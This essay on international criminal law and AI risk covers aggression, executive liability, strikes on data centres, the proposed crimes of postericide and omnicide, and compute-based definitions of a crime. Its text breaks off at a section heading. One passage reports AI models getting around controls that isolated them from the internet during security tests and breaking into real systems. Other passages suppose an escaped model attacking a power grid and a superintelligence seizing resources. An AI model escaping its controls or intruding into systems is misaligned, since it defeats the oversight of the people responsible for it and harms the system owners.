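Many international lawyers would judge a cyber operation by its effects. Code that opens a dam and drowns a town does the same kind of harm as a bomb, so it is hard to see why the law should treat it differently. Stealing a rival's AI model, on the other hand, is spying. Cases in between are harder, such as shutting down a country's hospital computers for a week. Patients might die, but nothing would be blown up, and a prosecutor would have to persuade judges both that this was armed force and that it was a manifest violation of the UN Charter.

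Hostile interference can be illegal without being force. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, a summary of the 1986 judgment, lists breaches of the ban on force separately from breaches of the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. Arming and funding the contras broke the duty not to intervene, but broke the ban on force only to the extent that it involved force. A government that used AI to flood another country's election with propaganda might break the duty not to intervene, but that would not make its leaders guilty of aggression.

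The crime of aggression requires an act by a state, which also leaves a gap when an AI system attacks on its own. If a model escaped a company's control and wrecked a foreign power grid, no leader would be responsible for aggression unless a government had sent the model or adopted the attack as its own.

### Could the head of an AI company be guilty?

Most company heads would not meet the leadership requirement, because they do not control or direct what a state does. The requirement also applies to accomplices, so an executive who knowingly supplies the software for an illegal invasion cannot be convicted of helping to commit aggression unless they have that power.

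The tribunals after the Second World War used a looser test of whether the accused could "shape or influence" the policy that led to war. Even so, they were reluctant to convict business leaders. Executives of the chemical company IG Farben were acquitted of aggression, although one judge later wrote that their work had been indispensable to the Nazi war machine. A tribunal in the French occupation zone did convict the steel magnate Hermann Röchling of aggression, but an appeal court overturned that part of the verdict.

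These judgments left open whether industrialists could be guilty. Just Security's *Complicity in a War of Aggression* notes that the IG Farben judges expressly refused to rule this out. In 1996 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, said that private-sector leaders could be responsible if they played a decisive role.

The states that drafted Article 8 bis then chose the narrower words "control over or to direct". During the negotiations, some argued that this still covered industrialists with effective control over a state's actions. Most scholars think it excludes people who only supply a war. A minority would include anyone whose contribution to the decision to use force was indispensable, even if they held no office.

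The disagreement could matter if, for example, an AI company's chief executive persuaded a hesitant president to attack by saying that the company's model could disable the enemy's missiles. On the minority view, the executive might be guilty, since the attack would not have happened without that persuasion. On the majority view, advising and supplying a government does not amount to controlling it, so the executive would need real power over the government, such as a seat in a war cabinet with a say in the decision.

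### Bombing a rival's data centres

The crime of aggression is a more immediate legal risk for a government that tries to stop an AI project by force. Bombing a data centre abroad means using weapons against another state's territory, even if the building is private and unguarded. The strike would be illegal unless the attacker acted in self-defence or had the Security Council's approval.

Israel set a precedent in June 1981 when its aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, which it said Iraq would use to make atomic bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A government that bombed a data centre would have a similar justification but perhaps a weaker case on the facts, since the chips that train a dangerous model can also run ordinary commercial software.

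But an illegal strike is not always a crime. When states adopted Article 8 bis, they agreed that character, gravity and scale must together justify calling a violation manifest, and that none of the three can be enough alone. A single night raid on an empty building might not meet this standard, but a campaign against dozens of sites that killed hundreds of people probably would. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Reform of the ICC's jurisdiction over the crime of aggression* explains that even then, the Court could not try leaders from non-member states without a Security Council referral.

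### Can a treaty declare that such strikes are not aggression?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to solve this problem in the draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a member state take "Protective Actions" against any country or group that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's limits. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members would agree that such actions "shall not be construed as an act of aggression".

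The draft limits this power. The evidence must be credible, the force must be necessary and proportionate, and states should normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. An attacker must publicly explain its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and it may not seize territory or change the regime. The treaty's Executive Council would review each strike afterwards.

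The draft also applies to countries that never joined. Any AI development that exceeds its training limits without permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A single training run above 10²⁴ FLOP in a non-member country, including one that had withdrawn, could therefore expose that country to attack. The draft acknowledges limited expertise in international law, which matters most for these provisions.

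The clause would have some force between members. A state can consent to foreign military action on its soil, as governments do when they invite allies to help fight a rebellion. The Nicaragua judges also saw nothing to stop a state from agreeing to limit its own sovereignty. A government that signed the treaty would find it awkward to complain when another member enforced it.

Advance consent may not be enough, though. The government in power at the time of the strike might object, even if an earlier government had signed the treaty. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as one of the few rules that states cannot waive by agreement. Judges at the International Criminal Court would apply the Rome Statute's definition of aggression and would not have to accept another treaty's label. They might still treat the consent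 clause as evidence that the Charter violation was not manifest.

In the Nicaragua case, the United States accused Nicaragua of breaking its promises on matters such as free elections. The International Court of Justice found no binding promise, and added that breaking such a promise could not justify force even if it were binding. An AI treaty would differ because its members would have expressly agreed to enforcement by force, but a state still could not justify force by the breach alone.

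The clause cannot make it lawful to strike a country outside the treaty, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never agreed to it. An attacker would have to show that the Charter itself allowed the strike. The draft relies on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. A training run is neither an armed attack nor a sign that one is about to happen, and the people running it may have no wish to hurt anyone.

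The institute would reply that nobody could defend themselves once a hostile superintelligence existed, so waiting for the attack would be fatal. If the danger is as great as the institute believes, this is a serious argument, and stronger than Israel's in 1981. But every state would judge the danger for itself. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor's economy could cite the same clause, and a non-member would have no vote in the review that followed.

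Security Council approval would avoid these difficulties, because an authorised strike would be lawful against members and non-members alike and so could not be aggression. But the United States and China could veto a strike on their own data centres, just as they could veto a referral of their laboratories to the Court.

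## Does creating a risk of human extinction deserve a crime of its own?

There is a good moral case for punishing people who knowingly put all of humanity in serious danger, even if nobody dies. Whether that case applies to AI developers depends on how likely the danger is and how well people understand it, and experts disagree about both.

Existing international crimes do not cover people who create a risk of human extinction without attacking anyone. Two philosophers have proposed new crimes. Catriona McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering humanity*, would punish people for creating the risk, while Émile Torres would punish the deliberate destruction of humanity.

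### Postericide

McKinnon calls the proposed crime postericide. A person would commit it by "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon expects only large organisations, such as states and multinational companies, could do this systematically, though a court would still have to try individuals.

McKinnon illustrates the idea with two invented climate cases. In one, an American president ignores the scientists and pulls out of the Paris climate agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil fuel company develops a way to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which works until a financial crash destroys the company and temperatures shoot up. The second case is closer to AI, because a private company takes a chance on an unproven technology that affects everyone.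 McKinnon does not claim that any real person has committed postericide.

The definition depends on what "near extinction" means. A species can be near extinction because few members are left, as when one epidemic could have killed the few thousand early humans living in east Africa. But eight billion people would also be near extinction if a physics experiment were going to destroy the Earth tomorrow, and a tiny population might be safe if a benign AI reliably managed its reproduction.

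McKinnon therefore asks whether an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that could kill everyone at once or keep shrinking the population until nobody is left. Postericide is creating such a mechanism or making an existing one worse. A superintelligence with hostile goals and the power to act on them would be an extinction mechanism, so training a model that might become one could count as postericide.

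The crime does not require anyone to die. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where a prosecutor only has to show that the driver was over the limit, not that the journey was likely to kill someone. Legislators set the limit based on how many deaths drivers cause at each alcohol level. National law has many endangerment offences of this kind, but McKinnon finds no precedent for one in international criminal law.

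### Who is wronged if the danger passes?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, partly because extinction would end all future human progress. McKinnon does not rely on this argument, because international criminal law exists to protect people, not the progress of knowledge.

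McKinnon instead argues that an extinction mechanism damages the security of people alive now and people born later. Security covers the future as well as the present, since freedom from violence today is worth little to someone who cannot count on it tomorrow. Without security, people cannot rely on any of their other rights.

This argument is easier to accept for a danger that lasts. If a company secretly trains a dangerous model and deletes it before anything happens, it is less obvious that anyone was harmed. One could reply that a family living above a leaking gas pipe is unsafe even if it never finds out and the gas never explodes.

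The philosopher Larry May argues that international crimes target people because of a group they belong to, such as an ethnic or religious minority. A danger to everyone does not single anyone out, so May's theory would exclude postericide. McKinnon rejects this part of the theory and prefers the view of Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, who think international courts may step in whenever a state commits or permits widespread violations of basic rights, regardless of why the victims were chosen.

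### Punishing a risk without knowing its size

Nobody can calculate the exact chance that a given policy or training run will end in extinction. McKinnon argues that this need not matter, and borrows three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue. When a danger meets all of them, people should act on it without waiting for a precise probability:

- **Massive loss:** the possible loss is enormous.
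- **Significant likelihood:** people understand well how the loss would come about, and the conditions for it are building up.
- **Costs that are not excessive:** preventing the loss is affordable, given its size and the other important demands on resources.

Climate change fits these conditions well. Scientists know how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure their accumulation, so they can call extreme warming a serious danger without agreeing on how likely it is.

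### Omnicide

Torres wants a separate treaty against omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres considers this urgent because technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses may soon allow many governments, groups or even individuals to cause human extinction on their own.

Torres argues that omnicide is distinct from genocide and crimes against humanity, and the legal definitions of those crimes support this. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a particular national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A scientist who releases an engineered virus because they think the planet would be better off without people has no such intent. The scientist may also be acting alone, while a crime against humanity requires a state or organisational policy.

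Omnicide would not cover AI developers who want a successful product or a lead over their rivals and hope that everyone survives. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how AI could kill almost everyone without anyone wanting that outcome. In one scenario, robots gradually take over the economy and politics, landowners find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

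Even someone who intends to kill may not intend to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman also imagine rival countries that program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a border. One violation triggers another until the war kills nearly everyone. The governments meant to defend their territory, so they would probably not be guilty of omnicide as Torres defines it. If an AI system decided to kill humanity, there might be no human with the required intention.

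Omnicide would therefore apply mainly to people who use AI as a weapon against all of humanity, while postericide better fits people who build a dangerous system without wanting anyone to die.

### Does AI meet Shue's conditions?

Human extinction would clearly be a massive loss. The second condition, that people understand how the loss would happen, is harder to meet. McKinnon lists AI alongside nanotechnology, synthetic biology and particle accelerators as dangers for which there is much less evidence and reliable theory than for climate change or nuclear war.

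That was in 2017, and the case has become more detailed since. The main fear is still a superintelligence with goals its makers did not choose. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström explains that almost any goal would give such a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people.

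There is also some evidence from real systems. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during tests. The company first blamed its own procedures, and later partly blamed the models' biased and reckless reasoning.

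Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security failures, which people have long experience handling. The incidents are evidence that AI systems can escape controls, but no system has come close to killing everyone, so the claim that an escaped system could do so still depends on argument.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls the fear of human extinction "widely exaggerated". Klainerman wrote after OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, and accepts that many of AI's recent mathematical results are correct. But Klainerman argues that existing systems improve themselves only within frameworks that people design, and have not shown that they can invent new concepts or keep improving without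 human help. The paper compares this to biology, where researchers can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one from ordinary chemicals.

If Klainerman is right, AI does not meet Shue's second condition, because nobody can explain how a runaway superintelligence would arise. But an AI system that is very good at hacking, persuasion and designing viruses might be dangerous without inventing new concepts. Klainerman also accepts that failures of control matter even when nobody means any harm.

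The third condition concerns what the world would lose by stopping. In an essay that offers some support here, Klainerman urges companies to build AI tools for science and medicine instead of machines that surpass people at everything. If they can do that, the world would lose far less from a ban on the most dangerous work than from a ban on AI.

### How far apart the experts are

A defendant could point out that experts disagree greatly about the size of the risk. The estimates below come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which repeats results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers; *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026); and Klainerman's notes.

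| Who | Chance | Of what, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey (median of 1,321) | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power, no date |
| Forecasters in a tournament on existential risks | About 3% | Extinction from AI this century |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
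| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These people were answering different questions, and the figures do not show the disagreement within each group. The mean in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The 272 experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities, but that figure is not comparable because "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

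Forecasts about AI are also unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record on such questions and that wording changes their answers. Researchers' median dates differed by more than 69 years for two similar milestones: AI automating all labour and AI doing most jobs as well as a typical human. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

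*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and they agreed far more closely than human experts do. But their agreement is weak evidence of the actual risk, because the models learn from much the same human writing.

McKinnon replies that people can know an action makes disaster more likely without knowing by how much. Häggström adds that developers should have to show that the risk is small. This is a sensible rule for a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run, but in a criminal court the prosecution would have to prove that the danger was serious, and the defence could call experts like Klainerman.

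Warnings from inside the companies would not be enough for a conviction. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon produced no emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warnings, which is the kind of evidence a prosecutor would need.

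### Could the benefits justify the risk?

AI might cure diseases or prevent other disasters, so some risk might be worth taking. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that everyone choose a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He chose 2%, reasoning that humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from them.

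Häggström estimates that the current risk is well into double-digit percentages and thinks this is far too high, but does not give a figure for an acceptable risk. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means an average of 8,000 deaths, though Häggström warns that such calculations become unreliable when they multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss. The risk also accumulates with each release. If every new model carried a 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

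Another question is who should decide whether to take such a risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, but the heads of AI companies have not asked the rest of the world. Requiring every person's consent would give anyone a veto over any large project, so Häggström suggests democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand.

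The benefits could still matter in a trial. Stop Ecocide's *Experts must confront challenging aspects of defining ecocide* describes a proposed crime of severe environmental damage under which judges would weigh the harm against expected social and economic benefits. If an AI crime used the same test, a company could argue that its model might cure cancer, and judges would have to compare that hope with a probability of extinction that experts cannot agree on. A government that had openly approved the project after public debate would have a stronger defence than a company that made the decision alone.

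### Everyday risks

Ordinary people also endanger others without their consent. Decker notes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that anyone who drives to work might run someone over, and that playing outside could spread a disease that wipes out humanity. If those activities are acceptable, imposing a risk of death cannot be wrong in itself.

McKinnon thinks extinction risks are different because everyday risks are reciprocal. Drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being able to drive. In AI, a few companies impose the risk on billions of people who have no similar power over them. Häggström accepts that crossing a street could conceivably set off a global catastrophe, but the chance is too small to worry about.

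Decker is right, however, that the objection still depends on how large the risk is. The law allows driving but punishes drunk driving because drunk driving is much more dangerous, and lawmakers can use accident records to decide where to draw the line. They have no records of past human extinctions to help them draw a similar line for AI.

The first nuclear test shows how hard it would be to draw the line. Before the test took place in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem. Their report, dated 1946, found ignition very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable".

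The physicists understood the mechanism and had calculated that it would probably not work, so under Shue's conditions they were probably not guilty of anything like postericide. AI companies cannot make an equivalent calculation. Häggström compares the physicists' report to the one OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and also called for more research.

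### Regulation or punishment?

Many people who fear extinction would rather regulate AI than prosecute its developers. Häggström calls for "fierce regulation" in the United States followed by binding international agreements, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on limits and inspections. A regulator can stop a dangerous project before it begins, without having to prove what anyone was thinking. No one could be tried after an extinction, so the threat of punishment is useful only if it changes behaviour beforehand.

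Punishment could also make the danger worse. McKinnon warns that a law against postericide might drive powerful people to hide what they are doing, or weaken international courts that are already fragile. Concealment would be a particular problem in AI, where outsiders learn about dangerous behaviour partly from test results that companies publish. Such a law would also give executives who now speak openly about the risk a reason to stop.

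Others think the threat of prison is necessary. David Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) argues that building AI that could go rogue and kill people is endangerment, and that prosecution "should be on the table". According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger, who helped set up the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

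Krueger also rejects the excuse that everyone else is doing it. An AI company might make the stronger argument that the race will continue anyway and that a careful company makes it safer by taking part. This would be a weak defence under McKinnon's definition, because the crime covers a type of conduct, whatever difference one company makes. A drunk driver cannot escape conviction by saying that a drunker friend would otherwise have driven. But if the company were right, the law would punish it for reducing the danger.

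McKinnon does not think trials are the main purpose of making postericide a crime. In the New Institute interview *What is hope to you?*, McKinnon says most architects of genocide never face the Court, but the idea of genocide has still changed how people judge such acts. The idea of postericide might do the same. The comparison is weaker for AI, because few people defend genocide once they know the facts, while many experts think building advanced AI is harmless or even admirable.

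Punishment and regulation can also work together, as they do with alcohol limits for drivers. If governments agreed on a limit for AI training, a court could convict someone for deliberately breaking it without deciding how likely extinction was. Governments would still have to settle the dispute about probability well enough to agree on the limit.

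## How precisely could the prohibited conduct be defined?

Governments could define the crime precisely by forbidding AI training that uses more than a published amount of computing, or that is done without a licence. Developers would then know in advance what they could not do. But a computing limit would miss dangerous models that took little computing to train, and could be out of date within a year or two. A broader definition could cover those models, but it would leave developers unsure what was illegal, and judges would have to resolve the doubt in the developers' favour.

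No court has considered such a definition, so how the International Criminal Court's rules would apply to one has to be inferred from the Rome Statute and from laws on weapons, drugs and the environment.

### What the Rome Statute requires

Articles 22 to 24 of the Rome Statute contain the principle of legality. In the text published by the International Criminal Court, they set several rules that an AI crime would have to satisfy:

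- The conduct must already have been a crime within the Court's jurisdiction when it took place.
- Judges must read the definition strictly and may not extend it by analogy. If it is ambiguous, they must choose the reading that favours the accused.
- The Court may impose only the penalties in the Statute.
- Nobody is liable under the Statute for conduct before it came into force in 2002.
- If the law changes before the final judgment, the version more favourable to the accused applies.

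The ban on analogy would matter a great deal because AI changes so quickly. Suppose the Statute made it a crime to train "a model" with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company got the same abilities by linking twenty smaller models, each below the limit. Even if the judges thought this just as dangerous, the ban would require them to acquit.

International courts have sometimes loosely applied the principle of legality, which requires that conduct already be a crime when it is committed. Killean's *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?* gives the example of forced marriage, which judges in Sierra Leone accepted as a charge. Killean thinks this flexibility suits acts that everyone abhors and is harder to justify where clear prohibitions are lacking. It would be harder to justify for AI development, because governments fund it and compete to host it, and an executive could hardly have guessed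 that it was a crime.

The principle of legality does not require perfect certainty, however. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling products that only pharmacists could sell complained to the European Court of Human Rights that French law defined medicines too vaguely. The court rejected his complaint, partly because people who run a business can be expected to take legal advice about its risks. AI companies employ many lawyers, so a definition that leaves some cases uncertain could still be fair to them.

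### Defining the crime by its result

The simplest option would be to punish people whose AI causes a catastrophe. Lawmakers would then have to set a threshold for how much harm counts as one. A California law signed in 2025, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Any such threshold is arbitrary, but a court can apply it.

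A crime defined by its result would not cover a dangerous training run that happened to harm nobody, and it could not be enforced after human extinction. Prosecutors would still find it hard to assign responsibility among the many people who contributed. Developers would also know which outcome to avoid, but not which training runs they could safely start.

### Defining it by what the model can do

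The danger comes from a model's abilities, so a law that banned dangerous abilities would target it most directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set the limits in their draft treaty by ability, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

Their definition of superintelligence covers any AI capable enough that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", an ability that would be hard to prove because no laboratory can test for it directly. A narrower law could name abilities that testers can measure, such as an AI's ability to guide an untrained person through making a virus or to copy itself to other computers without permission. But the company would learn whether its AI had these abilities only during or after training, when it might already have committed the crime.

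A model's abilities can also grow after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how users can get more from a finished model by letting it reason at length, generating many answers and keeping the best, or connecting it to a document library. Suppose a company trains a model in March that shows no dangerous abilities in testing, and in June a customer finds a way to bring them out. If the law forbade training a model "able to" do these things, whether the March training was a crime could be disputed. Strict construction would probably protect the company.

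Lawmakers could avoid much of the difficulty of defining the offence by making it a crime to ignore an order to stop training. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would monitor medium-sized training runs, and the treaty's technical body could halt a run that showed worrying abilities. A developer who received the order and carried on would know exactly what the law forbade. This offence would not cover runs that the inspectors did not know about, so lawmakers would also have to ban unreported training.

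### Defining it by compute or a licence

Compute is the easiest basis for a clear rule because a company decides how much to use before it starts. The draft treaty sets compute limits, requiring reporting and approval from 10²² FLOP and imposing a ban above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues point out that treaties often use numbers to avoid arguments over words. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

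Even a numerical limit needs careful drafting. Chips can calculate at different levels of precision, so a training run's total depends on how its operations are counted. The draft therefore uses either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of a finished model. But it is unclear whether a developer who trains the same model further in ten sessions, each just below that limit, has carried out one run or ten, and a criminal court would have to resolve that ambiguity in the developer's favour.

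The draft leaves groups of chips unmonitored up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the chips run at half their theoretical speed using 8-bit numbers, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore reach the reporting level of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

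A licence rule would be clearer still, because a developer either has written approval or does not. The draft requires approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between the two limits. It also allows only training methods on an official list, so a developer would not have to guess whether a new method was dangerous.

But a licence rule would criminalise unlicensed runs whether or not they were dangerous. Either government could make a rival company's project a crime by refusing to sign. Member states might accept such a rule in an ordinary regulation but hesitate to add it to the Rome Statute alongside genocide, because the Statute covers only the most serious crimes of international concern.

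Four hypothetical cases show how differently the definitions would work. The last column assumes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Case | Result | Capability | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10²⁶ FLOP run produces a model that could kill millions, but nobody is hurt | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A new method produces an equally dangerous model with 10²³ FLOP, and nobody is hurt | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
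| A 10²⁵ FLOP run produces a harmless weather model | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, unless exempt |
| A customer makes a small model far more capable, and thousands die | Covered | Depends on when it is tested | Not covered |

The draft treaty deals with cases like the weather model by allowing exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The small dangerous models are a more serious problem, and there may be more of them each year.

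### How well does compute track capability?

Compute is still a useful guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that general capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that models trained with more compute scored better on difficult tests. The analysis left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. A prosecutor might face the same problem, since a company that does not publish its figures would have to be compelled to disclose them.

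A fixed compute limit would become less useful over time because newer models do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) identifies a series of models that matched earlier ones while using less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

At the slower rate, after two years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The hidden cluster of 16 chips would then need about 81 days instead of two years. At the faster rate, after one year it would need only 12 days. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2.

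This is why the draft also bans research into better training methods. If the ban worked, the limit would stay meaningful for longer. But "research that advances toward superintelligence" is much harder to define than a numerical limit, and many techniques that make dangerous models cheaper to train do the same for harmless ones.

Developers can also use existing techniques to get around a limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: further training a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute when running the model. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to build the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

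Training is also shifting toward a second stage, in which companies teach a model that has already learned from large amounts of text to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that compute for this stage grew about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the first stage grew four to five times a year. Reasoning training can add a lot of ability for little compute. If that continues, a model could stay far below a legal compute limit and still exceed the abilities the limit was meant to catch.

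*Beyond Training* compared the existing legal thresholds and found that none imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training. It concluded that thresholds are still useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold for a more modest purpose than deciding who goes to prison. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the developer can try to prove otherwise. The Rome Statute puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor, so the International Criminal Court could not simply presume that a large model was dangerous and make the accused disprove it. Exceeding the limit would itself have to be the crime, as it is with drink-driving. The comparison is imperfect because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, while the effect of a given amount of alcohol on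 drivers stays the same.

### Could a lawful run become a crime overnight?

If the limit has to fall as methods improve, someone must be able to lower it quickly. Both versions of the draft treaty let the director-general of the treaty's agency lower a limit immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. Approval would take a majority of a 15-member council in the earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In the later version, the council would start with only the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

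Suppose a company finishes a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP on Monday, when the limit is 10²⁴. On Tuesday the director-general lowers the limit to 5 × 10²³. Monday's run stays lawful, because under Article 22 the conduct must have been a crime when it took place. If a second company reads the announcement and starts an identical run on Wednesday, it could be guilty.

A run already under way on Tuesday is a harder case. Large runs can last for months, so this one might have passed the new limit before anyone announced it. The company could be punished for continuing after it knew of the change, but not for the computing it had already done. A fair rule would give it a short time to save its work and shut down. The draft has no such grace period, perhaps because its duties fall on governments. The director-general's order would create criminal liability only in countries that changed their own law or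 whose law automatically adopted the new figure.

The Rome Statute could contain such an automatic link by making it a crime to exceed "the limit in force under the AI treaty at the time". A developer could look up the limit on any day, so the rule would give fair notice. The stronger objection is that, in the later draft, the United States and China choose the director-general through the Executive Council, so their appointee would be setting the content of a crime in the Rome Statute, which neither country has joined.

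An emergency limit could also expire before the people who broke it were tried. Article 24 gives the accused the benefit of any more favourable law adopted before the final judgment. If a company broke a limit on day ten and the council let it expire on day thirty, the company's managers might go free even though they had broken it knowingly. Germany's criminal code deals with this by allowing punishment under a temporary law after it expires. An AI crime would need a similar clause.

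### Putting the details in an annex

The Rome Statute already contains a crime that depends on a separate list. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) makes it a crime to use weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, but only if they are subject to a comprehensive ban and listed in an annex to the Statute. The member states have never adopted the annex, so the provision does not apply to any weapon.

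According to Opinio Juris' *The Rome Statute Does Not Criminalise Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2015), negotiators in Rome narrowed the rule to listed weapons so that it would not cover nuclear weapons. They then dropped an express ban on chemical and biological weapons, apparently because some thought it unfair to ban the weapons that poorer countries might use without banning those of richer countries.

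Lawyers still disagree about the effect. Some argue that another war crime in the Statute, using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", plainly covers most chemical weapons. The post replies that judges should not impose a ban on chemical weapons that the states at Rome knowingly rejected. Similarly, if campaigners proposed an amendment to add an AI crime and it failed, defence lawyers could cite the failure as evidence that the existing crimes do not cover AI development.

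When member states did want to ban more weapons, they bypassed the annex. In 2017 the ICC Assembly of States Parties amended Article 8 itself to add biological weapons, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Governments then had to ratify these amendments, which takes years. Mackintosh notes in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that the crime of aggression took seven years to come into effect after states agreed on its text. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 2,200-fold in that time, so a compute limit written into the Statute could be useless before it applied to anyone.

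A numerical limit could be set or changed more quickly in the Elements of Crimes. Under Article 9 of the Rome Statute, two-thirds of the members of the Assembly of States Parties can amend the Elements without ratification. But the Elements must be consistent with the Statute, so the Statute would still have to define the basic conduct, such as training an AI model above an internationally agreed limit.

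Other treaties have lists that are easier to change. Under the 1961 UN drug convention, a commission of 53 governments can add a drug on the advice of the World Health Organization, and the change binds each member once that member is notified. The Chemical Weapons Convention has schedules of toxic chemicals for inspectors to monitor. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent that was not on the schedules. The convention's members agreed in November 2019 to add the Novichok family, and the change took effect in June 2020.

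Novichok was already illegal as a weapon before states agreed in 2019 to add it to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. An AI law could copy this structure, with a general ban on training dangerous models and a compute limit that decides which runs need inspection. The general ban would catch small dangerous models, but it would bring back the uncertainty about what a model can do. The chemical ban also depends on the maker's purpose, a test that would rarely cover AI companies because they do not usually intend their models to kill.

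### How national courts treat such lists

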